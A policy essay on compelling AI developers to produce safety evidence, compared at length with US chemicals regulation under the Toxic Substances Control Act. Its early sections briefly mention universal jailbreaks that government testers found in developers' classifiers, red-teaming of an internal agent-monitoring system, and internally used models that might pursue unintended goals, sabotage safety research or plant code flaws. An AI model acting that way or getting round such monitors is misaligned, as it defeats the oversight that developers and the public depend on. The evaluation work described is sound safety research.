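# Compelling AI developers to produce safety evidence that regulators cannot produce themselves

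## Why regulators depend on developers for evidence about AI risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what current systems can do. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and sell access to them through chatbots and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Governments worry that one of these models might evade human control, find and exploit flaws in critical computer systems, or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The company that built a model has most of the information about whether it can do any of these things.

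The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists what developers know and outsiders usually do not: which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model performed on the company's own tests. Outsiders cannot make up for this by building a comparable model, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If that growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The legal problem is how to make developers produce this evidence, and share it with someone able to judge it, before anyone is harmed.

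### The kinds of evidence

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the outputs. With white-box access, a tester can also examine the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), mount stronger attacks and train the model further. Grey-box access shows only part of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests.

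*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more than an ordinary customer's black-box access to a filtered version of the model. Even the few with special arrangements rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The public product hides the upper limit that testers want to find, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that screen requests and answers. When the product refuses, the tester cannot tell whether the model could have answered. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says a better test needs a "helpful-only" version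 of the model that was never trained to refuse, with the classifiers switched off. It adds that testers should ideally be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

Outside evaluation also needs time. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, had about a week. Evaluators who rely on the public product can start only after release, when a warning may come too late, and limits on the number of requests may prevent them from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. They also may not know which model their results describe, because providers sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed model without notice when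 their servers are overloaded, and sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation.

Outsiders can do more to test how well a developer's safeguards hold. Anyone who gets past the filters of a public product has proved that the filters can fail. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they work, because the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. To find out how close a safeguard came to failing, a tester needs the classifier itself, its thresholds and its error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers to two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government testers found several weaknesses, including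 universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their protections. Developers also use some safeguards only internally, where customers cannot test them. David Rein of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

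Training records cover the data, how it was filtered, the computing power used and the intermediate versions of the model. They bear directly on risk, since researchers have shown that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A finished model's answers give only indirect clues about what its developer removed. Computing power also matters legally, because several US laws and bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can estimate how many operations a developer used, but confirming the number requires the developer's logs. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their data practices private, including security and competition, but secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

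Incident logs record what went wrong, or nearly did, once people were using the system. The AI Incident Database, a public substitute, holds more than 2,000 reports, but *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that such collections cover tangible harms from deployed systems and leave out vulnerabilities and near misses. The operator of a service can also produce figures that a researcher with an ordinary account can neither produce nor check. For example, OpenAI's platform data indicate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania.

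Records of internal use are the hardest for an outsider to replace, because there may be no public product to examine. Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and generate training data, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. If such a model were compromised, or pursued goals its developer did not intend, it could manipulate safety research or plant exploitable flaws in code. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want developers to report which tasks these models perform, how long they run without human steering, who has access to them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, calls for quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU Code calls for a description of how a model has been used in development,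 but neither specifies that developers must report these details. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this weakness to rules that were written for products and impose obligations only once a product reaches the market.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can inspect the model, fine-tune it and test what it does without its safeguards. This access helps a good deal with capability evaluations, but it is a poor substitute for training records and doesn't show how the developer uses its models in-house.

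Developers do not know everything a regulator would like to learn from them. They cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurance that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. So although companies already have some of the missing evidence in their files, somebody has to run tests to produce the rest.

### Two burdens of proof

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence on a question, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

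Suppose a regulator must decide whether to keep a model off the market because it gives too much help with biological weapons. The developer tests for this, as the law requires, and submits the results, which meets its burden of production. The tests show that the model helped novices with some steps and failed at others, and experts disagree about what that means. Because the results are inconclusive, the model goes on sale if the regulator bears the burden of persuasion and stays off the market if the developer does.

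A legislature can place the two burdens on different parties. When it leaves both with the regulator, the firm benefits from a lack of evidence. According to EWG's *Regulation of New Chemicals, Protection of Confidential Business Information, and Innovation*, testimony from an American environmental group, the less information there was about a new chemical's safety under the old US chemicals law, the faster it could reach the market.

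The usual argument for placing the burden of proof on the firm rests on its access to information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, draws this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to resume its case about nuclear tests. He reasoned that where irreversible damage threatens, the burden should fall on the party causing the threat, since that party may hold most of the necessary information. The article applies this reasoning to AI developers, who "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them.

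This is a strong argument for requiring developers to produce evidence. It is harder to justify requiring them to prove that their models are safe, because that assumes a developer can fully understand its model, and at present none can. Applied strictly, the rule would keep every frontier model off the market. Some people would accept that result because they think nobody should sell a product that nobody can show to be safe. Others would say it gives up large benefits to avoid dangers that may not exist. The two sides disagree about who should bear the uncertainty that remains after all feasible testing, and more disclosure will not settle that.

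### Four legal instruments

A disclosure duty obliges a firm to report what it already knows or has already done. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training activities and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers play the part of attackers. Kolt and colleagues would extend reporting to upcoming training runs, dangerous capabilities and near misses. SB 53 also relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. Disclosure is the least demanding of the instruments, but a company that ran no test has no result to report, and it may have reasons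 not to run one.

A testing mandate fills the gap in evidence by requiring the firm to run tests it might otherwise skip and report the results. Somebody still has to specify the tests, and the firm still carries them out on its own product. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation as a warning. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported "undue pressure" from management.

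An approval requirement keeps a product off the market until the firm produces evidence that convinces the regulator it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases such a scheme for AI on US drug law, which Congress tightened in 1938 after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes requiring developers to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator, using evidence about the model's outputs, internals and training.

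The showing could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reviewer treats the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. In their illustrative example, risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher. It is far from clear how anyone would show that a language model's risk is below that threshold, and Buhl and colleagues call the methods early-stage. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that use them, although most practitioners there think they do.

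Without a legal duty, an evaluator's access depends on the goodwill of the company under evaluation. An access duty obliges the firm to let the government or an outside assessor run its own tests, so the firm no longer chooses them. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also cover computing records, board minutes and staff interviews. The main objections are that access could leak trade secrets, expose the model's weights to theft and take up the developer's staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think most of these problems can be managed with safeguards from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, monitored sessions, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Another concern is that governments may struggle to hire and keep people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and prefer private auditors under public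 supervision.

### The circular problem

If a law lets a regulator order tests only after finding that a product may be harmful, the regulator cannot make that finding without the data the tests would produce. The firm has no duty to run the tests unless ordered to, so the product stays on sale, and the lack of bad results begins to look like a sign of safety.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 worked in roughly this way. A U.S. Senate report (2015) recorded the concern that the finding the Act required was often hard to make without the information that testing would supply. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2015) called the requirement a "Catch-22".

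Legislators can decide which models require safety evidence without testing them first by using a criterion such as the amount of computing power used in training. But a computing threshold will cover some harmless models, and it will miss some capable ones as developers learn to improve performance by using more computing power when a model answers and less when it trains.

Governments face a related "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. Even if they wait, much of the evidence may never appear unless someone has a duty to produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) concludes that "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence", and proposes measures such as letting courts compare a developer's safety documentation with that of its peers. This leaves open how much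 evidence is worth the cost of producing it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for registration and reporting requirements, but also warned against overregulation that stifles innovation.

### The comparison with chemicals

Chemicals law is the natural comparison because private firms sell products whose hazards may go undetected until someone pays for tests, and those firms hold most of the relevant information. Under the 1976 US chemicals law, regulators often needed evidence of risk before they could require the tests that would produce such evidence. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, so there are decades of results to examine.

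A chemical keeps its structure after sale, but developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and new techniques can make a model more capable after its release. This difference matters for the design of a law because a test completed before launch may be a poor guide to the product a few months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

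AI also has few standard tests. Creager's *To Test or Not to Test* recounts that when Congress passed the 1976 Act, the law's advocates could point to new, rapid laboratory tests for genetic damage as a way to screen chemicals for cancer risk. The Act did not end up requiring those tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research into comparable measures for AI as immature and fragmented. Anyone writing a testing mandate for AI therefore has to decide who will design the tests and who will replace them when they go out of date.

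## 1976 to 2015: a chemicals law that needed evidence of risk before it could order tests

By the mid-1970s the United States had laws on air and water pollution, food, drugs, pesticides and workplace safety. Most of the environmental and workplace laws dealt with a chemical only when it escaped, reached workers or became waste. Congress found that people were being exposed to many chemicals, some of which might be dangerous. In 1976 it passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of regulating industrial chemicals from manufacture to disposal.

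Congress also declared, in the Act's statement of policy, that developing adequate data should be "the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" chemicals. But firms had to run and pay for tests only after EPA had justified requiring them, usually one chemical at a time.

### How the Act worked

Under Section 5, a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began manufacturing a new chemical. The notice had to describe the chemical and its expected production volume and uses, and include any test data the company already had. The company did not have to run new tests, and few did. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. Testing could take more than a year, and some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

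EPA filled the gap with models that predicted each new chemical's effects from tested chemicals of similar structure. Their accuracy varied with the effect being predicted. In a 2001 PPG Industries study of polymers, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about effects on algae in roughly a quarter of cases. EPA believed its methods were more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a danger, but it had not validated their overall accuracy for regulatory use.

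Section 5(e) gave EPA one strong power over new chemicals. If EPA lacked the information to judge a chemical that might present an unreasonable risk, it could ban or limit production until the data arrived. EPA could not order tests under this section, but a company that wanted the limits lifted had a reason to run them. By 2005, companies had submitted 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500. In over 1,600 of those cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after EPA indicated that it was planning controls. If EPA did nothing, production could begin when the 90 days ran out. Unless EPA had issued a rule requiring a fresh notice, the company could then make more of the chemical than it had forecast, or sell it for new uses, without telling EPA.

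About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the Act allowed them to stay. EPA could review them but generally had no duty or deadline to do so. Section 4 let it order tests by rule. Section 6 let it restrict or ban a chemical that "presents or will present an unreasonable risk", provided it chose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. Section 8 let it demand companies' existing records and unpublished studies by rule, and required companies to report evidence of substantial risk without being asked. Section 14 let companies claim much of what they submitted as confidential.

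### One chemical's route through section 4

Chief Judge Wald (1988), in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, recounted the history of a test rule for 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a colourless liquid that factories convert into metal soaps and other industrial products. No finished product contained EHA, so EPA was concerned about the roughly 400 workers who handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year.

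In May 1984 the Interagency Testing Committee, a group of federal scientists who nominated chemicals for testing, gave EHA priority. EHA's structure resembled that of chemicals known to cause cancer in animals, and the committee found too little information about its long-term effects. EPA then had a year to start writing a test rule or explain why it would not. It held two public meetings and proposed a rule in May 1985, less than two weeks before the deadline.

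Before ordering tests, the Act required EPA to find that EHA "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient to determine its effects, and that testing was necessary. Risk depends on both toxicity and exposure, so EPA needed some evidence of each. For toxicity, it had a few animal studies of EHA and its chemical relatives. In one, 71.1% of exposed animals showed fetal toxicity, against 4.4% of the unexposed group, but the studies used doses 10 to 30 times what a worker might receive. EPA conceded that an important study was not good enough for assessing human risk, which helped it argue that existing data were insufficient.

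EPA had no measurements of exposure. It inferred that EHA sometimes touched workers' skin, because about 100 processing plants handled it, tasks such as filling drums could cause splashes, and no federal rule required gloves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, replied with a survey of glove use and a laboratory test of whether EHA soaked through gloves. EPA pointed out that the survey relied on unchecked answers from managers who knew the association would use them to comment on the rule. Even so, a quarter of the companies that responded reported occasional skin contact. The laboratory had tested only two types of glove, although workers used five.

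EPA (1986) issued the final rule that November, to take effect on December 20. It required a 90-day study of organ damage, a study of harm to the developing fetus, and a study of how the body absorbs and processes EHA. Three days after the rule took effect, the association and four manufacturers asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to strike it down. The court refused to suspend the rule in the meantime, so the companies ran the tests, and EPA received the last results in June 1988, four years after the nomination. The court upheld the rule that October.

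The industry had argued that EPA must show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not before it could order a test. Wald rejected this because Congress had written "may present" in section 4, on testing, and "presents or will present" in section 6, on regulation, so a test order had to require less certainty than a restriction. If a test order needed a probable risk, a restriction would need something stronger than probability, and nothing in the Act suggested that. The House committee had also explained in its report on the bill that an agency able to show an actual unreasonable risk should be regulating the chemical, not testing it. But the committee ruled out orders based on "mere conjecture or speculation". The court therefore required EPA to have a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed and that the chemical was toxic enough at that exposure to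 create an unreasonable risk.

EPA could rely on inferences about exposure, even when industry offered contrary evidence, unless that evidence made exposure merely speculative. It also did not have to show repeated exposure, because a single dose of some chemicals may harm a fetus. The court recognised that a stricter rule would force EPA to wait for government-funded studies or for a private researcher to happen to publish the right result. It held that EPA's reading of the law was reasonable and deserved deference, not that it was the only possible reading.

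This standard was generous, but it only eased the circular problem. Somebody had already tested EHA and similar chemicals on laboratory animals. If nobody had studied a chemical or anything like it, EPA would have struggled to show more than a theoretical risk. The Act also held EPA to "substantial evidence", a more demanding form of court review than agencies usually face. Another appeals court, in a passage Wald quoted, described the agency's task as proving "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". EPA still had to document that doubt in a full rulemaking, answer public comments and possibly defend the rule in court.

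### The route through volume and exposure

The law also let EPA order tests without any sign of toxicity. EPA could do so if companies produced a chemical in substantial quantities and the chemical either entered the environment in substantial quantities or people had significant or substantial exposure to it. EPA still had to find that data were insufficient and testing was necessary. Like the computing thresholds in AI law, this route selected products by their scale before anyone knew whether they were dangerous.

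According to Richard Denison's *A near-sisyphusian task* (2011), EPA considered production substantial at one million pounds a year, release into the environment substantial at one million pounds or 10% of production, and human exposure substantial at 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, which wanted Congress to rewrite the Act, reported that EPA based virtually all its test rules on production, release and exposure because it rarely had enough data to show a risk.

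In 1990 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit generally upheld EPA's rule requiring tests of the solvent cumene. According to the summary in ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), the court accepted EPA's estimate of air emissions but rejected its finding on releases to water.

EPA had difficulty proving the numbers. EHA easily exceeded the production threshold, but its 400 workers would have fallen short of the 1,000 needed for substantial exposure. Companies knew how many of their own workers handled a chemical, but EPA often had to write a reporting rule under section 8 to find out. It often wrote another section 8 rule to collect unpublished studies, to show what was missing. In 2000 EPA proposed tests for 37 high-volume chemicals. When it finished the rule more than five years later, it could support the required findings for only 17, and it later dropped one of those.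 A second rule covered 19 chemicals, five of them repeats. Denison calculated that EPA had needed more than a decade to require basic tests of 30 chemicals.

### The asbestos ban

EPA faced a heavier burden to restrict a chemical than to order tests on it. Asbestos should have been an easy case, because scientists had studied it for decades. EPA began work on a rule in 1979, had a panel review more than 100 studies, and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

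Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Judge Smith (1991) objected mainly that EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation under the Act and no asbestos manufacture. The Act required the least burdensome adequate measure, so EPA should have started with the mildest options, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each before moving to a stricter one. EPA had not done this because it believed no exposure was free of risk, but the court replied that Congress had not told EPA to reduce risk to zero.

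The court also found the costs hard to defend. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. EPA argued that the true benefit was larger because it had counted only the lives saved over 13 years. The court agreed that this period was far too short, because a 20-year-old worker would still be at risk more than 30 years after the period ended. But it reasoned that EPA had chosen the period and so could not use the uncounted benefits to justify almost any cost.

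The likely replacements for asbestos had their own dangers. Plastic pipe, for example, is made with vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA had barely examined credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might make older cars less safe. It had also adopted some of its exposure estimates after the hearings closed, when the companies could no longer challenge them. For gaskets, those estimates accounted for almost 80% of the expected benefits.

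EPA could have corrected several of these mistakes. The court sent the rule back for reconsideration, praised EPA's work on brakes, and left in place the agency's power to ban products that companies no longer made. The requirement to assess every milder option was a more lasting obstacle because it would also apply to chemicals with far less research behind them. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the decision EPA never again tried to use the old Act to prohibit a chemical. The agency therefore had less to gain from a test rule, since it might be unable to act even on bad results.

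### The audit record

By 2005, EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began. Officials told GAO that a test rule took two to ten years to finish. EPA had reviewed about 2% of those chemicals internally and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals under section 6, the last in 1990. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (2013) still gave the number restricted as five.

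These figures do not mean that the other chemicals were dangerous, and they leave out some of the data that EPA obtained. EPA formally decided not to require tests for about 250 more chemicals, in some cases because companies or others had supplied the data after it began the process of requiring tests. Even so, when EPA looked in 1998 for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in volumes above one million pounds a year, only about 7% had information on all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour, and 43% had none.

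EPA began a new push for testing in 2009. By 2013 it had ordered tests of 34 chemicals and announced plans for 23 more, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a summary of testimony to Congress. EPA took three to five years to issue each test rule, and companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry it out. EPA had picked 83 chemicals for risk assessment but lacked the toxicity and exposure data it needed for 58 of them.

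### DuPont and the duty to report known risks

Section 8(e) should have worked better than section 4, because EPA did not have to make a finding first. A company had to tell EPA immediately if it obtained information that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical presented a substantial risk.

DuPont had used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) since 1951 to make Teflon and related products, according to an EPA memo on the case. In 2004 EPA accused the company of repeatedly failing to report evidence of substantial risk between June 1981 and March 2001. The missing information included results from studies of possible birth defects, as Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* describes. EPA also accused DuPont of withholding what it knew from people living near its West Virginia plant, where PFOA contaminated local water.

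DuPont settled in December 2005. It agreed to pay $10.25 million, the largest civil penalty EPA had collected up to then, and to spend another $6.25 million on scientific and educational programmes (ENR, *DuPont to Pay $10-Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*). Seven of the eight violations in the settlement concerned section 8(e). DuPont admitted no liability. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005).

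That defence points to a weakness in the duty to report. The company decides whether its own information shows a substantial risk, and if it decides not to report, EPA may not learn that it made that decision. The alleged failures in this case dated back more than 20 years when EPA filed its complaint. Penalties could reach $25,000 a day, and later $27,500. At those rates, one failure lasting from 1981 to 2001 would come to roughly $180 million, but DuPont paid far less to settle all eight violations. In a later case, Reliable Plant reported, DuPont paid $3.3 million to resolve 57 violations, many of them failures to tell EPA promptly about research indicating substantial risk. The average was about $58,000 per violation, less than some of the tests would have cost.

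The duty also covered only evidence of harm, so a company generally did not have to send EPA test results showing that a chemical was harmless unless an EPA rule required them. EPA wanted these results too, because they would have improved the models it used to judge new chemicals.

### The statute, the agency and the industry's defence

Some of this was due to poor management at EPA, which could have been fixed without a new law. In April 1990, GAO's *Toxic Substances* found that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals after more than 13 years. The testing programme had no overall objectives or strategy, and members of the committee that nominated chemicals often missed its meetings. Separate GAO testimony, also titled *Toxic Substances*, reported that EPA had not decided what level of risk would lead it to regulate a chemical and could not properly track its reviews of test results.

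EPA also left some of its powers unused. By 2013 it had not required companies to hand over the safety data they were already sending to European regulators, although section 8 gave it a way to do so. Its plan for existing chemicals did not set out the staff or money it would need. In 1994 officials estimated that issuing one test rule cost about $68,500 to $234,000. At that rate, separate rules for each of the roughly 2,800 high-volume chemicals would have cost between $190 million and $655 million.

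After 2009, a more determined EPA ordered tests of 34 chemicals in about four years, or about eight a year, compared with roughly seven a year between 1979 and 2005. The comparison is rough, and EPA had begun some of the later rules before 2009. Still, the rate should have risen more if lack of will had been the main problem. Having to make findings and write a rule for each group of chemicals seems to have held EPA back more.

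The chemical industry thought the old Act gave EPA enough power. Its representatives told GAO in 2005 that EPA could use section 8 to collect the test and exposure data companies already had, then order more tests under section 4 if it needed them. EPA officials replied that this meant spending months or years on one rule just to prepare for another. There was also a reasonable case for requiring some grounds for suspicion, since the requirement protected companies from paying for expensive tests on a hunch.

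The best evidence for the industry's view came from testing that companies agreed to do. In the early 1980s EPA often negotiated voluntary tests instead of writing rules, until a federal court held in 1984 that the Act did not allow this for chemicals the committee had nominated. EPA then turned to consent agreements, which it considered legally binding. These covered about 60 chemicals by 2005, and testing usually began in less than a year because EPA did not have to make the findings required for a rule. In 1998 EPA launched a larger voluntary programme with industry and environmental groups to obtain basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals.

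Cooperation was faster than rulemaking and reached many more chemicals, but it depended on companies' consent. By 2005, nobody had agreed to provide data on about 300 of the high-volume chemicals. EPA had promised to require tests of any chemical that companies left out, but it could do so only through the same slow rulemaking under section 4. A company that refused to volunteer could therefore expect to wait years before it had to do anything.

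## Why a firm may choose not to test its own product

A company that didn't test its chemical saved the cost of the test and had no results it could be accused of hiding. From the 1980s, American legal scholars used this kind of reasoning to explain why so much basic safety data was missing. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) reports that, as of 1984, nobody had run toxicity tests on about 80% of the toxic substances in commercial use. The scholars concluded that companies often had good business reasons not to find out whether their chemicals were safe, and that the law gave them additional reasons not to.

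### What a test is worth to the firm

Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, argued that lawmakers could get more and better data if they paid attention to the economics of research. As Wagner summarises her analysis, safety testing is expensive and buyers rarely reward it, because they cannot easily check or compare companies' safety claims.

A company also has more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one. If a chemical does not harm rats, the company has ruled out only a few kinds of harm from one kind of exposure. If the rats develop cancer, the result hurts the product immediately, even if scientists disagree about what it means for humans. When a company publishes a good result, competitors selling the same chemical can use it for free.

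Liability can further discourage testing, because people who sue over an injury generally have to prove that the product caused it, and the company's own research may be the best proof available. Wagner gives the example of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by A.H. Robins. After nearly three years of sales, the company's project coordinator wrote that it was "about time" to collect data on how the womb affected the device. A California appeals court later noted substantial evidence that Robins had consciously decided not to test the device before or during marketing.

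Sometimes the missing knowledge was easy to obtain. In 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control asked tampon manufacturers for safety research on toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, and received almost nothing. The agency ran its own study and within three to four weeks traced the illness to bacteria that thrived when women used tampons. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980. When one of the resulting lawsuits came to trial, the company still had not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection.

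These cases come from litigation, so they are a poor guide to how often companies behave this way. Too little testing can also hurt a company in court. Merrell Dow did little safety testing of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and lost some early lawsuits partly for that reason, although later research found that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if ever.

Wagner argues that the cost of investigating a possible harm is part of the harm, and that the company should pay for the investigation as well as the damage. Courts have occasionally reasoned similarly. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court made two hunters prove that they had not caused a man's eye injury, partly because they were better placed to know what had happened.

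Chemicals law usually put the burden on the government. *Closing Data Gaps*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, a network of American scholars who favour stronger regulation, calls this a "strong disincentive" for manufacturers to generate data. Applegate's *The Perils of Unreasonable Risk* (1991) proposed changing the 1976 Act so that EPA could more easily make industry produce data.

### When silence gives a firm away

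In theory, the market can solve this problem without a disclosure law. Suppose every company knows how dangerous its product is and can prove it. The company with the safest product publishes its results. Buyers then assume that the products of the silent companies are worse than average, so the safest of those companies publishes too. This continues until only the most dangerous product is left, and buyers assume the worst about it. The economist Sanford Grossman described this process, known as unravelling, in 1981.

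It can fail if some companies have not tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a model in which each company decides whether to pay for a test and, if the law leaves it a choice, whether to publish the result. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding something or simply doesn't know. Let H be the harm they expect from a silent company's product, and let q be the share of silent companies that never tested. Then:

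H = q × (average harm of all products) + (1 − q) × (average harm of products at least as harmful as H)

If every company has tested, q is zero, and the equation holds only when H equals the harm of the worst product, which is complete unravelling. If some companies have not tested, H falls between the average harm and the worst. A company whose result is worse than H then does better by staying silent, because buyers think it may be an untested company with an average product.

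Unravelling also depends on buyers believing the results, which might require an independent body to confirm them, and on buyers caring about the risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the product harms the people who buy it, so they pay less for one they think is risky. A business that uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon. When the danger falls mainly on outsiders, a company may lose few sales by saying nothing.

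### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A duty to publish all test results would bar companies from hiding bad ones, but Polinsky and Shavell show that it also makes testing less valuable to them. Without the duty, a company can run a test and publish the result only if it is good.

The duty to disclose also makes not testing less damaging to a company. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent company is hiding bad news, but when it is compulsory and the government enforces it, they conclude that the company has no results and assume its product carries an average risk. The company therefore gains less from testing.

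Even under the duty, a test has some value to the company, because knowing its product's risk lets it choose a more profitable price. But the company does not capture all of the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company gains exactly half of what society gains from the test, so it will skip some tests that are worth running for society.

Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can leave society better off. Firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, so buyers get more good news, but mandatory disclosure also gives buyers the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when each is better for society.

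The result depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers in the model know they will be fully compensated, so they have no reason to worry about the risk, and a disclosure duty makes no difference. The company still has a reason to test, because testing helps it predict its costs and set its price. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care in making the product. The model assumes that companies meet this standard and pay nothing, so the original problem returns.

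Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly control how much companies tested their products, it should also make them disclose the results. In practice, regulators don't know enough to control testing that well. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

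### A worked example

Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a new product. The product has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden danger, and a test that would reliably find it costs $2 million. If the company discloses a danger, it has to restrict the product and earns only $40 million, but nobody gets hurt. If it sells the dangerous product without restrictions, the harm to society is $500 million, of which the company pays $25 million in compensation.

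The table shows the average outcome of each choice. The last column is the company's sales earnings, counted as the product's entire benefit to society, minus the cost of the test and all of the harm.

| Company's choice | Company's calculation | Company's return | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell without testing | 100 − (0.2 × 25) | 95 | 0 |
| Test and hide any danger | 100 − (0.2 × 25) − 2 | 93 | −2 |
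| Test and disclose any danger | (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 40) − 2 | 86 | 86 |

Without a disclosure duty, the company is better off by 2 if it skips the test. If it tested and found a danger, it would hide the danger, because selling the product anyway would bring in 75 and disclosing would bring in 40. With a disclosure duty, the company is better off by 9 if it skips the test. The duty gives the company a stronger reason not to test, although society would gain 86 if the company tested and disclosed the result.

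A penalty above 9 for not testing would make testing the better choice if the regulator caught every company that skipped the test. If it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 18. The law could instead bar untested products and require companies to submit their results. The company would then earn 86 if it tested and nothing if it didn't.

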